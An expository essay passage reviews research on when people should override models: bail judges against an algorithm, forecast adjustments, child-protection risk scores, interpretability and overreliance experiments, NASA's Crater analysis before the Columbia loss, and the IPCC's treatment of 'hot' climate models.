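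Angelova and colleagues separated the first influence from the other two by training a new algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the recorded facts, once for the better judges and once for the worse ones. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the city's algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation and the worse judges underperformed theirs, so the difference between the groups came from something outside the recorded facts. That difference was large. The better judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the worse judges had rates 3.5 points above it.

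The judges had little information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without questioning the defendant. Besides the algorithm's inputs, the report included details such as the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charge, and any warning from the pretrial officer, for example that the defendant was a threat to a victim. Judges in the worse group were harder on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people with an officer's warning on file, although these warnings did predict misconduct.

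They also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case. The researchers looked at how judges ruled after a shift that included somebody arrested for a homicide or other serious violent felony while out on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the event is almost no help in judging the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, the release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for judges in the worse group and hardly changed for the better judges. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Non-white defendants' chances of release fell by 10 percentage points, and white defendants' by less than 1.

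The worse judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. To set it, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report doesn't give his finances. The better judges more often used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic factors, chiefly race.

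Private information may not explain all of the better judges' advantage. If treatment and supervision themselves keep people out of trouble, part of that advantage comes from what the judges ordered for the people they released, but in the comparison with the algorithm it looks like skill at choosing whom to release. The imitation test can't separate the two. The worse judges' reaction to violent crimes is clearer evidence, since they were plainly responding to something uninformative.

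### Sales planners who raise and lower forecasts

A company may forecast sales of thousands of products every month. Software produces the first figure for each product, and planners then raise or lower it to allow for things like a promotion or a competitor's move. Researchers can score these overrides directly because the actual sales are all eventually known.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, particularly when the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to be responding to irrelevant or less useful cues. The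 talk *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) mentions a large error in the previous forecast as one possible prompt for a change. A planner who raises this month's figure because last month's was too low may be reacting much as the bail judges did after a violent crime.

A planner can be right that a forecast is too low and still make it worse by raising it too much. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100, but a promotion lifts actual sales to 120. Raising the forecast makes it more accurate only if the increase is less than 40. A planner who knows about the promotion and raises the forecast to 160 is right about the direction but doubles the error from 20 to 40.

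Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies in *Light-touch forecasting* (2025). Planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and judging the size of a cut, but bad at judging the size of an increase. Optimism is one explanation, and Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues had already suggested a general bias towards it in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). A hopeful planner may raise a forecast without having learned anything new, while a planner who lowers one has probably heard some bad news.

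Predictable mistakes can at least be corrected. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that correcting planners' adjusted forecasts statistically for bias improved them. Fahimnia and colleagues designed a procedure that relies on planners only where they tend to be accurate. It performs about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut the time people spent on planning by 38 percent. Both approaches let a company use what a planner knows about a promotion or a lost customer without having to accept her estimate of its effect.

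### When a less accurate forecast earns more

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain of automotive spare-parts shops, where an algorithm managed the stock using sales forecasts as inputs. Letting merchants override those forecasts raised profit by 4.92 percent on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

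The two results are compatible because errors of the same size reduce accuracy equally but can reduce profit by different amounts. Suppose next month's sales of a part are equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12, and the shop stocks the number forecast. Each missed sale loses the shop $60, and each leftover part costs $10 to keep. The forecast with the smallest average error is 10, but a merchant overrides it with 12.

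| Actual sales | Cost of stocking 10 | Cost of stocking 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $20 | $40 |
| 10 | $0 | $20 |
| 12 | $120 | $0 |
| Average | $47 | $20 |

The merchant's override raised the average forecasting error from 1.3 parts to 2 but cut the cost by more than half. Someone scoring her forecasts on accuracy would mark the override as a mistake.

A well-designed stock system should already hold spares of anything that is expensive to run out of, in which case her change would count the same cost twice. She has also entered how much stock she wants as if it were how much she expects to sell. If the system's designers left out the cost of missed sales, it would be better to add that cost to the system, where it would apply to every product and not just the ones she notices.

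Profit can also rise because merchants focus their effort on high-margin products. The experiment covered 17,476 products and only 24 merchants, or more than 700 products per merchant. In the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the average product in the high-margin half gained about 10 stores and lost about 33, compared with 0.4 and 9 in the low-margin half. A measure that averages accuracy over all products gives a cheap fuse the same weight as an expensive gearbox. The researchers did find that a product's margin, its stage of life and the size of its supplier helped explain when overrides increased profit.

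The 4.92 percent is an average over everything the merchants did. It shows that people whose forecasts might score poorly can still be worth having, but not that the merchants forecast demand better than the software. The bail study avoided this problem because the law gives judges a single objective, which the researchers could measure.

### Risk and the benefit of a visit

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse also have a goal that differs from what the model predicts. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a child-protection agency. Each weekday, teams of about five workers reviewed the latest reports and chose which families to investigate, about 30 percent of the total. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports, the team could also look at a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home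 within two years. The score was based on child-welfare records that the workers could already see, and they were free to ignore it.

Children whose cases came with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, with no change in the overall number of investigations. Workers investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of the healthier ones. They didn't do this by following the score, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to things it didn't cover, such as family structure and what had changed since earlier reports.

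Grimon and Mills think that the workers were considering how much a visit would help as well as how much danger a child was in. Suppose one child has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, which a visit would reduce to 38 percent because the family already has a caseworker. Another has a 15 percent chance, which a visit would reduce to 5 percent. The score ranks the first child higher, but visiting the second would prevent five times as much harm. A worker who chooses the second child overrides the ranking while accepting both risk estimates. Something similar may happen in hospitals. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, a 2026 study, found no clear advantage for early-warning scores over clinical judgment, and raised the possibility that clinicians are better at recognising patients whose course can still be changed.

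The 21 percent measures the benefit of giving the score to people who were already deciding without it. Judging whether their overrides were worthwhile requires comparing their decisions with decisions based on the score alone. The agency could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done by itself, on both children's health and fairness between groups. This estimate is less secure than the trial's main result because it depends on assumptions about investigations that never took place.

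Grimon and Mills point to two features of the setting that may explain why these workers used their discretion so much better than most of the bail judges. The workers had information the tool lacked, above all the new allegation itself, and they knew the tool was built on past records. They also decided in groups, so a worker reacting to last week's terrible case had to persuade four colleagues. The trial did not vary either feature separately, so both explanations remain plausible guesses.

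### Information gained by asking

College advisors can collect information that a model lacks by meeting students. In a program at Georgia State University, specially trained advisors met students regularly and had an alert system that flagged those at academic risk. In a randomised trial of 1,037 students, those in the program had a graduation rate 7 percent higher after six years. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, asked how much of this difference depended on things the advisors knew and the algorithm didn't. They had logs of 5,269 meetings, in which advisors recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counselling.

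Their test compares students who look alike in an algorithm's data. If advisors used only that data and their interventions had no effect, similar students who received an intervention should later do no better or worse than those who didn't. For five interventions, the outcomes did differ. The researchers estimate that two out of three of the advisors' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning the advisors matched them to students using knowledge the algorithm lacked.

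If an intervention helps everybody, the students who get it will do better even if advisors hand it out at random, so a link between getting it and doing better doesn't by itself show expert targeting. The researchers accept this, and prove that no amount of such records can establish expert targeting without an experiment. They also didn't have the alert system's old risk predictions, so they had to work from the students' recorded characteristics. At the usual 5 percent threshold, one of the 20 tests would pass by luck on average, though the five that passed are well above that.

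The advisors' written comments make the result more believable. They mention money trouble, family circumstances and career plans, which could easily change the advice a student needs. A bail judge reading a report before a five-minute hearing has no comparable chance to find out whether a defendant can get to court. But the advisors' conversations with students may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Eleven institutions ran the program, and it had significant positive effects only at Georgia State.

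A college could add some of what its advisors learned to the algorithm, such as whether a student has fallen behind on fees. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest giving bail algorithms the facts that the better judges use. Once an algorithm includes a fact, knowing that fact is no longer a reason to override it. Facts as unusual as Glotz's broken leg would still be missing, because a model can't learn how much weight to give something that hardly ever appears in its data.

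## Whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch its errors

The college advisors and child-protection workers who used their discretion well had information that their models lacked. An analyst who traces an estimate relies instead on seeing its dependencies and expects to notice if one of them is wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that expectation in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

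### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model multiplied each input by a fixed number of dollars and added up the results.

The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with all eight. The "clear" versions showed the dollar amount attached to each input, while the "black-box" versions showed only the inputs and the final price. The researchers built the two formulas to give the same rounded price for every apartment but one. A fifth group had no model.

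In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then saw twelve more. The groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. The first ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last two exploited a weakness in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its bathrooms alone added $1.05 million, so the model's price was much too high.

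The researchers measured correction as the distance between each person's final price and the model's. When the model had overpriced an apartment, a bigger distance generally meant the person had corrected more of the error. People could do well on this measure without knowing why the model was wrong.

People understood the clear two-input model best, as measured by how well they could predict its output. According to the published version of the paper (2021), their guesses missed by $132,000 on average, compared with $261,000 for the clear eight-input model, with the black-box models in between. But people who saw the clear two-input model followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate.

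On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw a black box. The two-bathroom apartment had a real selling price, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. People with a clear model were less accurate on it than people with a black box, and people with no model were more accurate than those who had one. The model did help on ordinary apartments, where the average error was $331,000 without it and between $232,000 and $248,000 with it.

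A second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and found the same pattern. In a third, participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the clear versions no longer did any measurable harm.

The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, they dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, which might have influenced people's own prices. Half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model overpriced both, so a lower figure means more correction:

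| What participants saw | Average price given, 726 sq ft | Average price given, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Clear model, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear model, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

The warning led people to correct more of the error, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with distraction, although the researchers didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

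### Using a formula and looking for its faults

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a flat fee. An analyst who knows her field and already disagrees with the model has more reason to examine it closely. Her job may also include finding where the model would fail, whereas the participants were asked only to price the apartment in front of them.

The researchers did have that task, and the workings helped them with it. They designed the trick apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, although seeing the same formula made participants worse at pricing a strange apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that designing the trick apartments would have been harder with a black box.

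This is encouraging for tracing, provided that someone tries to make the model fail, but discouraging for a review process that shows the reviewer the formula and assumes she has checked it. The researchers suggest adding a second program that flags unusual cases, and hiding the model's internals until the user asks for them. They didn't test either idea, though their hand-written warning shows what a good flag might achieve.

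### What counts as relying too much

Accepting a wrong estimate isn't always a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applicants with identical records, for whom a model makes the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults. If relying on the model is appropriate only when it turns out to be right, the lender should have followed it for one applicant and ignored it for the other, even though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld instead judge reliance by whether the lender had reason to expect the model to do better than she would. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time should usually defer to a model that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though the model will occasionally be wrong.

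A fair test of overreliance has to account for what people believed beforehand and how far the model should have changed their minds. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) controlled for prior beliefs and compared people's decisions with a standard of rational behaviour. They found that interpretable models, whose reasoning a person can read, can still lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies. The amount of overreliance also varied between models that seemed equally interpretable.

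Part of the reason may be that people are less careful with models that look simple. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people a model as a set of rules, any of which was enough for a "yes", and as a logically equivalent points score. People relied more on the points score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole-number points with fractions, people behaved much as they did with the rules, apparently because the score looked more complicated and they took more care. An analyst could similarly think she has checked a model when she has only found it easy to read.

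### Overriding a score without its workings

People who see no workings can also be bad at spotting a model's errors. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were true. Each account came with a verdict from a simulated lie detector and a measure of its confidence, but no reasons. The detector was right 89 percent of the time for one group and 54 percent for the other, and participants knew which kind they had.

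The researchers scored performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The better detector scored 0.90 by itself, but people using it scored 0.76. The weaker detector scored 0.54 by itself and people using it scored 0.57, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People adjusted the better detector's ratings most when it called an account a lie. They moved those ratings about 17 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale, but when it called an account true, they moved the rating only about 3 points the other way. They also departed further from more confident accusations. This is partly because a confident rating lies near the end of the scale, so anyone who answers near the middle will be far from it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people didn't depart further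 from more confident ratings when the detector called an account true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to call someone a liar. Neither tendency helps people identify which accusations are wrong.

College admissions officers seem to have had the opposite response, with the score hardly affecting their decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two models on past admissions, one on a single year of data and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

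If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, showing them the higher one would have helped applicants. It raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But only about 4 percent of applicants with differing scores were admitted, so a gain of one percentage point would be substantial, and the experiment can't rule that out.

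The result also doesn't show that the officers caught bad scores. Officers who ignored every score would produce the same result as officers who discounted only the misleading ones. Lee and colleagues measured only whether the score changed the decision, because admissions have no agreed right answer for judging the officers or the models.

### The record of people and AI together

The lie-detection result fits an older pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

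Those experiments used AI systems that are now several years old, and the average covers very different tasks. The child-protection workers in Grimon and Mills's 2026 trial seem to be a later exception, but they had information that the tool didn't use. The participants in the lie-detection study had no such information.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from studies of AI explanations to find what the successes had in common. In 21, people given an AI's answer and an explanation did no better than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In three, they did better than both, but they also did so without the explanation, when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld credit the explanation in the remaining five, and in all five it helped people check whether the answer was right. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which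 explanations allowed checking when the results were already known. But at least one of the five comes from a series of experiments that directly varied how hard the answers were to check.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the recommendation was wrong.

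In the first of five studies, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no detectable difference on the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes too.

They explain the pattern by comparing the effort each option takes. A person can solve the maze herself, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. On a small maze, solving it takes little more effort than checking the highlighted route. On a large maze, solving it takes a long time but following the route is still fairly easy, so checking becomes attractive.

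The later studies supported this account. Routes that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, so a highlighted line worked better than a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. This is a reason for caution about the apartment experiments, where people earned the same fee however carefully they worked.

The mazes also made checking unusually easy, because the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible break in a wall. The apartment formula had no such sign, so people could spot the error only if they already knew that "$350,000 per bathroom" was wrong for a tiny apartment.

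### Understanding a model and verifying it

Understanding how a model reaches its answer is different from verifying that the answer is correct. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model's output were no better at correcting its large errors. Some people who couldn't see the model's calculation corrected more of the error, perhaps because they noticed that three bathrooms was unusual for a one-bedroom apartment.

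Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight text. Asked where Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can be confident that the answer is right. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighting shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer.

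An answer that people can verify is useful even from a poor model. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time on her own accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other cases herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

Seeing a fault in the reasoning is weaker evidence than seeing that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so a person who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer.

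An explanation may also omit information the reader needs to compare the options. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI recommends one as the nearest. Highlighting a route to that exit shows that it is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, though they haven't tested this. A reviewer has the same difficulty with a report that presents evidence only for the option it recommends.

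Forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can verify the answer when the decision is due. The library analyst can't check a 12-week estimate until the move is over, but she can check some of what it depends on. She can redo the arithmetic with a calculator, and records of earlier moves may show whether jobs run long 30 percent of the time, as the simulation assumes. If the library kept no records, she could understand every line of the simulation and still not know whether the 30 percent was right.

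## Two physical simulations that experts set aside

The people pricing apartments had never used the model before, but engineers and scientists who know a simulation well are better placed to judge it, and they sometimes reject its output for reasons they can state. In January 2003, engineers set aside a formula's prediction of serious damage to the space shuttle Columbia. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, set aside the results of a group of climate models in 2021 because they simulated faster warming than other evidence supported.

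A reason for discounting a simulation is stronger if it rests on evidence independent of the model and applies within the range where people have tested the model. It is also stronger if the experts would have given the same reason if they had liked the output.

### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon protected its leading edge. The launch film didn't show which of these the foam had hit, or what damage it had done.

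The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers tried to work out the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated from the film that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and struck at about 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. An engineer then entered the estimates into Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates a tile:

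depth = 0.0195 × d × (V − C)^(2/3) × (L/d)^0.45 × F^0.27 / (T^(1/6) × S^(1/4))

Here d, L and F are the foam's diameter, length and density, and T and S are the tile's density and strength. V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the surface, and C is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The constant 0.0195 came from fitting the formula to test results.

V depends heavily on the angle of impact. For foam moving at 750 feet per second, V is about 257 feet per second at 20 degrees and 65 at 5 degrees. The foam would have struck the flat, tiled areas at about 5 degrees and the curved leading edge at closer to 20, so the engineers needed to know where it had hit.

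Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. A hole that deep would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry, which could have burned through it.

### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, thought the real damage would be milder than Crater predicted, for two reasons. Crater had overstated the damage in earlier tests, so engineers regarded it as a "conservative" tool. It also left out the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer part. The team concluded that the foam would have stopped at the dense layer.

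Both statements about Crater were true, but it was based on tests of pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches. The team believed the foam was 640 times larger than that, and the Board later put the figure at 400. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody had believed such large debris could hit the shuttle.

Someone checking the formula's inputs one at a time could have missed how unusual this impact was:

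| Property of the debris | Range behind Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 |

Three of the formula's four inputs were within their limits, but the diameter was three times its limit. Tripling the size of a piece in every direction multiplies its volume by 27.

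A tool that overstates the damage from small impacts may understate the damage from large ones, especially if damage rises sharply beyond some threshold. The team had evidence of such a threshold. It wrote on one slide that foam could do significant damage once it had broken through a tile's coating, and that small differences in energy then mattered. Yet the team wrote in the slide's title that the test data "Indicates Conservatism", and put the comparison between the foam's volume and that of the test pieces on the bottom line.

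The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this strike. Boeing had recently moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced analysts in Huntington Beach.

### A second warning, about the leading edge

The team used a similar formula for the carbon panels on the leading edge. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing small cylinders of ice at the panels. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate them. Only one of the 15 possible strike locations the team had calculated was on the leading edge, and the angle there was 21 degrees.

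The engineers discounted this warning too. They judged that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate a panel at angles up to 21 degrees. That limit was just high enough to cover the scenario they were assessing. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the argument, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

The ice cylinders were 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, or about 2.3 cubic inches each. The foam had roughly one twenty-fourth the density of ice but more than 500 times the volume of a cylinder, so it weighed about 22 times as much. Weight alone doesn't determine whether a panel breaks, since soft foam and hard ice behave differently. But the difference in weight shows that comparing densities wasn't enough to predict whether the foam would break a panel.

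### What NASA decided

The team wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have tried to take. The Board counted three separate requests for them, and none succeeded. Managers wanted to know who had a "mandatory" need for the pictures, and the engineers couldn't prove they needed them without first seeing the damage.

On January 24, a manager summarised the team's analysis for the officials running the mission. He told them that the tiles might have significant damage, but that nobody had found a "safety of flight" issue. The officials treated the damage as something to repair after landing. Shuttle managers had expressed the same view a week earlier, before any analysis started.

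Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Hot air had entered the wing through a hole in panel 8 of the leading edge, a part that Crater didn't model. Investigators later fired foam at spare shuttle parts. Foam that hit tiles at low angles did insignificant damage, but a 1.67-pound block fired at a panel 8 made a hole about 16 by 17 inches.

The accident therefore didn't show that Crater was accurate. The engineers may well have been right that it exaggerated the damage to the tiles, but they had no good evidence for this at the time. The leading-edge formula did give a correct warning about the part that failed, but it had been tested only on small pieces of ice, and one correct warning doesn't show that it was reliable. The Board judged NASA's damage-prediction tools inadequate.

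The team took Crater's limits as a reason to expect less damage, when those limits should have made them less sure how much damage there was. Suppose the engineers had been 90 percent sure of their argument, and that if the argument was wrong, there was a 10 percent chance of a fatal burn-through. The chance of losing the crew would still have been 1 percent, which is easily enough to justify taking a photograph.

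Checking might also have saved the astronauts. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done had it known about the damage, and found that the crew could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. If managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage could be catastrophic, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible.

### Climate models that ran hot

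Climate scientists often compare models by how much warming they project when carbon dioxide doubles. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming after the climate has fully adjusted. The transient climate response is the warming at the time of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 70 years. It is lower because the climate has not fully adjusted by then.

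Modelling centres around the world run the same set of experiments so that researchers can compare their results. In CMIP6, the sixth generation of this project, 18 percent of the models had an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C, and 27 percent were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. Hausfather and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, and explained it further in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

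A 2020 review used temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes to estimate a likely range for sensitivity of 2.6 to 4.1°C. It didn't rule out higher values, and the researchers' own summary on the website Skeptical Science gave a 6 to 18 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. The hot models' high sensitivities were therefore possible, but there were so many hot models that a simple average made high sensitivity look too likely.

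The IPCC had previously relied mainly on such averages, treating every model as equally credible. For its 2021 assessment it did the following:

1. It took three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched past temperatures, and averaged their results.
2. It ran an emulator, which is a much simpler climate model, using the sensitivity best supported by the evidence.
3. It combined the two into an "assessed" projection for each scenario of future emissions.

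The assessed projections had 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the raw average, depending on the scenario. Measured from the 2015–2020 level, that is 15 to 29 percent less warming.

### Correcting a model without discarding it

The IPCC published its assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. A scientist studying local heatwaves or harvests still had to use the original models. In *Too Hot To Be True*, a talk for researchers who study the effects of climate change, Lange (2022) warned that those effects appear earlier and grow larger by 2100 in CMIP6 than in the previous generation of models.

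Hausfather and colleagues suggested using only models with a transient response between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections, but it discards 40 percent of the models, and a model that warms too quickly can still be informative about other things, such as rainfall. Projections of drought in the North American southwest, for example, vary widely between models for reasons largely unrelated to their sensitivity.

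The other suggestion keeps all the models. To study a world that is 2°C warmer, a researcher takes each model's results from the point when it reaches 2°C. A hot model might get there in 2040 and a cooler one in 2060, but the researcher can use the rainfall patterns from both. The researcher then needs a separate estimate of when the real world will reach 2°C. This method corrects the hot models' timing, which the evidence counts against, and keeps their other results. Some effects can depend on how fast the world warms, so the models' results aren't perfectly comparable.

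Hausfather and colleagues also wanted to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Some climate scientists objected to discounting the models at all, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues in their 2022 letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

### Has the climate judgement held?

Much of the case against the hot models comes from recent warming. Researchers plot each model's past warming against its transient response and draw a line through the points. They then use that line to estimate the real transient response from the observed warming. Nearly all published estimates of this kind excluded the fastest-warming models.

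The method can go wrong if something temporarily held back the observed warming. In recent decades the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled, while models simulated a pattern more like El Niño, in which that region warms and raises temperatures worldwide. If the cooling was partly natural variation, a model with the right sensitivity could appear to warm too much.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, estimated the effect of this variation and removed it. They also used satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. Their range for the transient response is 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with 1.2 to 2.4°C in the IPCC's assessment. They conclude that it is becoming harder to exclude the most sensitive models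 entirely. Applying the 2.2°C cut-off would exclude some models within their range.

The satellite record also counts against models at the other end, those with low warming. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), from CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, reports that these models don't match the measurements. *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, by the same researchers for the Frontiers Planet Prize, adds that many of the high-sensitivity models agree well with the measurements.

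Other recent work supports the IPCC's central estimate. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still estimated the transient response at about 1.8°C, matching the IPCC's best estimate. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, found that moderately sensitive models most closely reproduced the size of the energy imbalance. But the models that best match its size may not be the ones that best match its trend, and climate models in general fail to reproduce how fast the imbalance has grown.

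These disagreements undermine a strict upper cut-off more than they undermine the IPCC's decision to stop weighting all models equally. Using a cut-off means assuming that the models above it are wrong, and the evidence for that has weakened. Unequal weights require only that some models fit the evidence better than others. The new studies still find that some do, though they disagree about which.

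### Comparing the reasons

The claim that Crater was conservative came from Crater's own calibration tests, so it added no information about an impact of this size. The formula did leave out the dense layer in the tiles, but nobody had measured whether that layer would stop a large block of foam, so the engineers didn't know how much difference the omission made.

The climate scientists had much better evidence, because thermometer records and traces of ancient climates don't depend on climate models. Their evidence wasn't completely independent, though, because they used the models to convert past warming into future warming. If all the models share a mistake about the Pacific, that mistake can carry over into the corrected estimate. Evidence from the last ice age is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on recent Pacific temperatures.

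Both groups were working partly outside tested conditions. The raw average and the IPCC's corrected figure are both extrapolations to the end of this century, but the IPCC could test the models against the past climate and give less weight to those that did badly. The shuttle engineers had no impacts of similar size to test Crater against, and their argument assumed that its errors would stay in the same direction at 400 times the tested volume.

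We can't know how the engineers would have reacted to a milder prediction in January 2003, but the argument that Crater overstates damage can only make a prediction less alarming. If Crater had predicted a shallow dent, the same argument would have made the team more confident, even though the foam would have been just as far outside the range Crater had been tested on. The team was also under one-sided pressure, because managers wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe before they would act.

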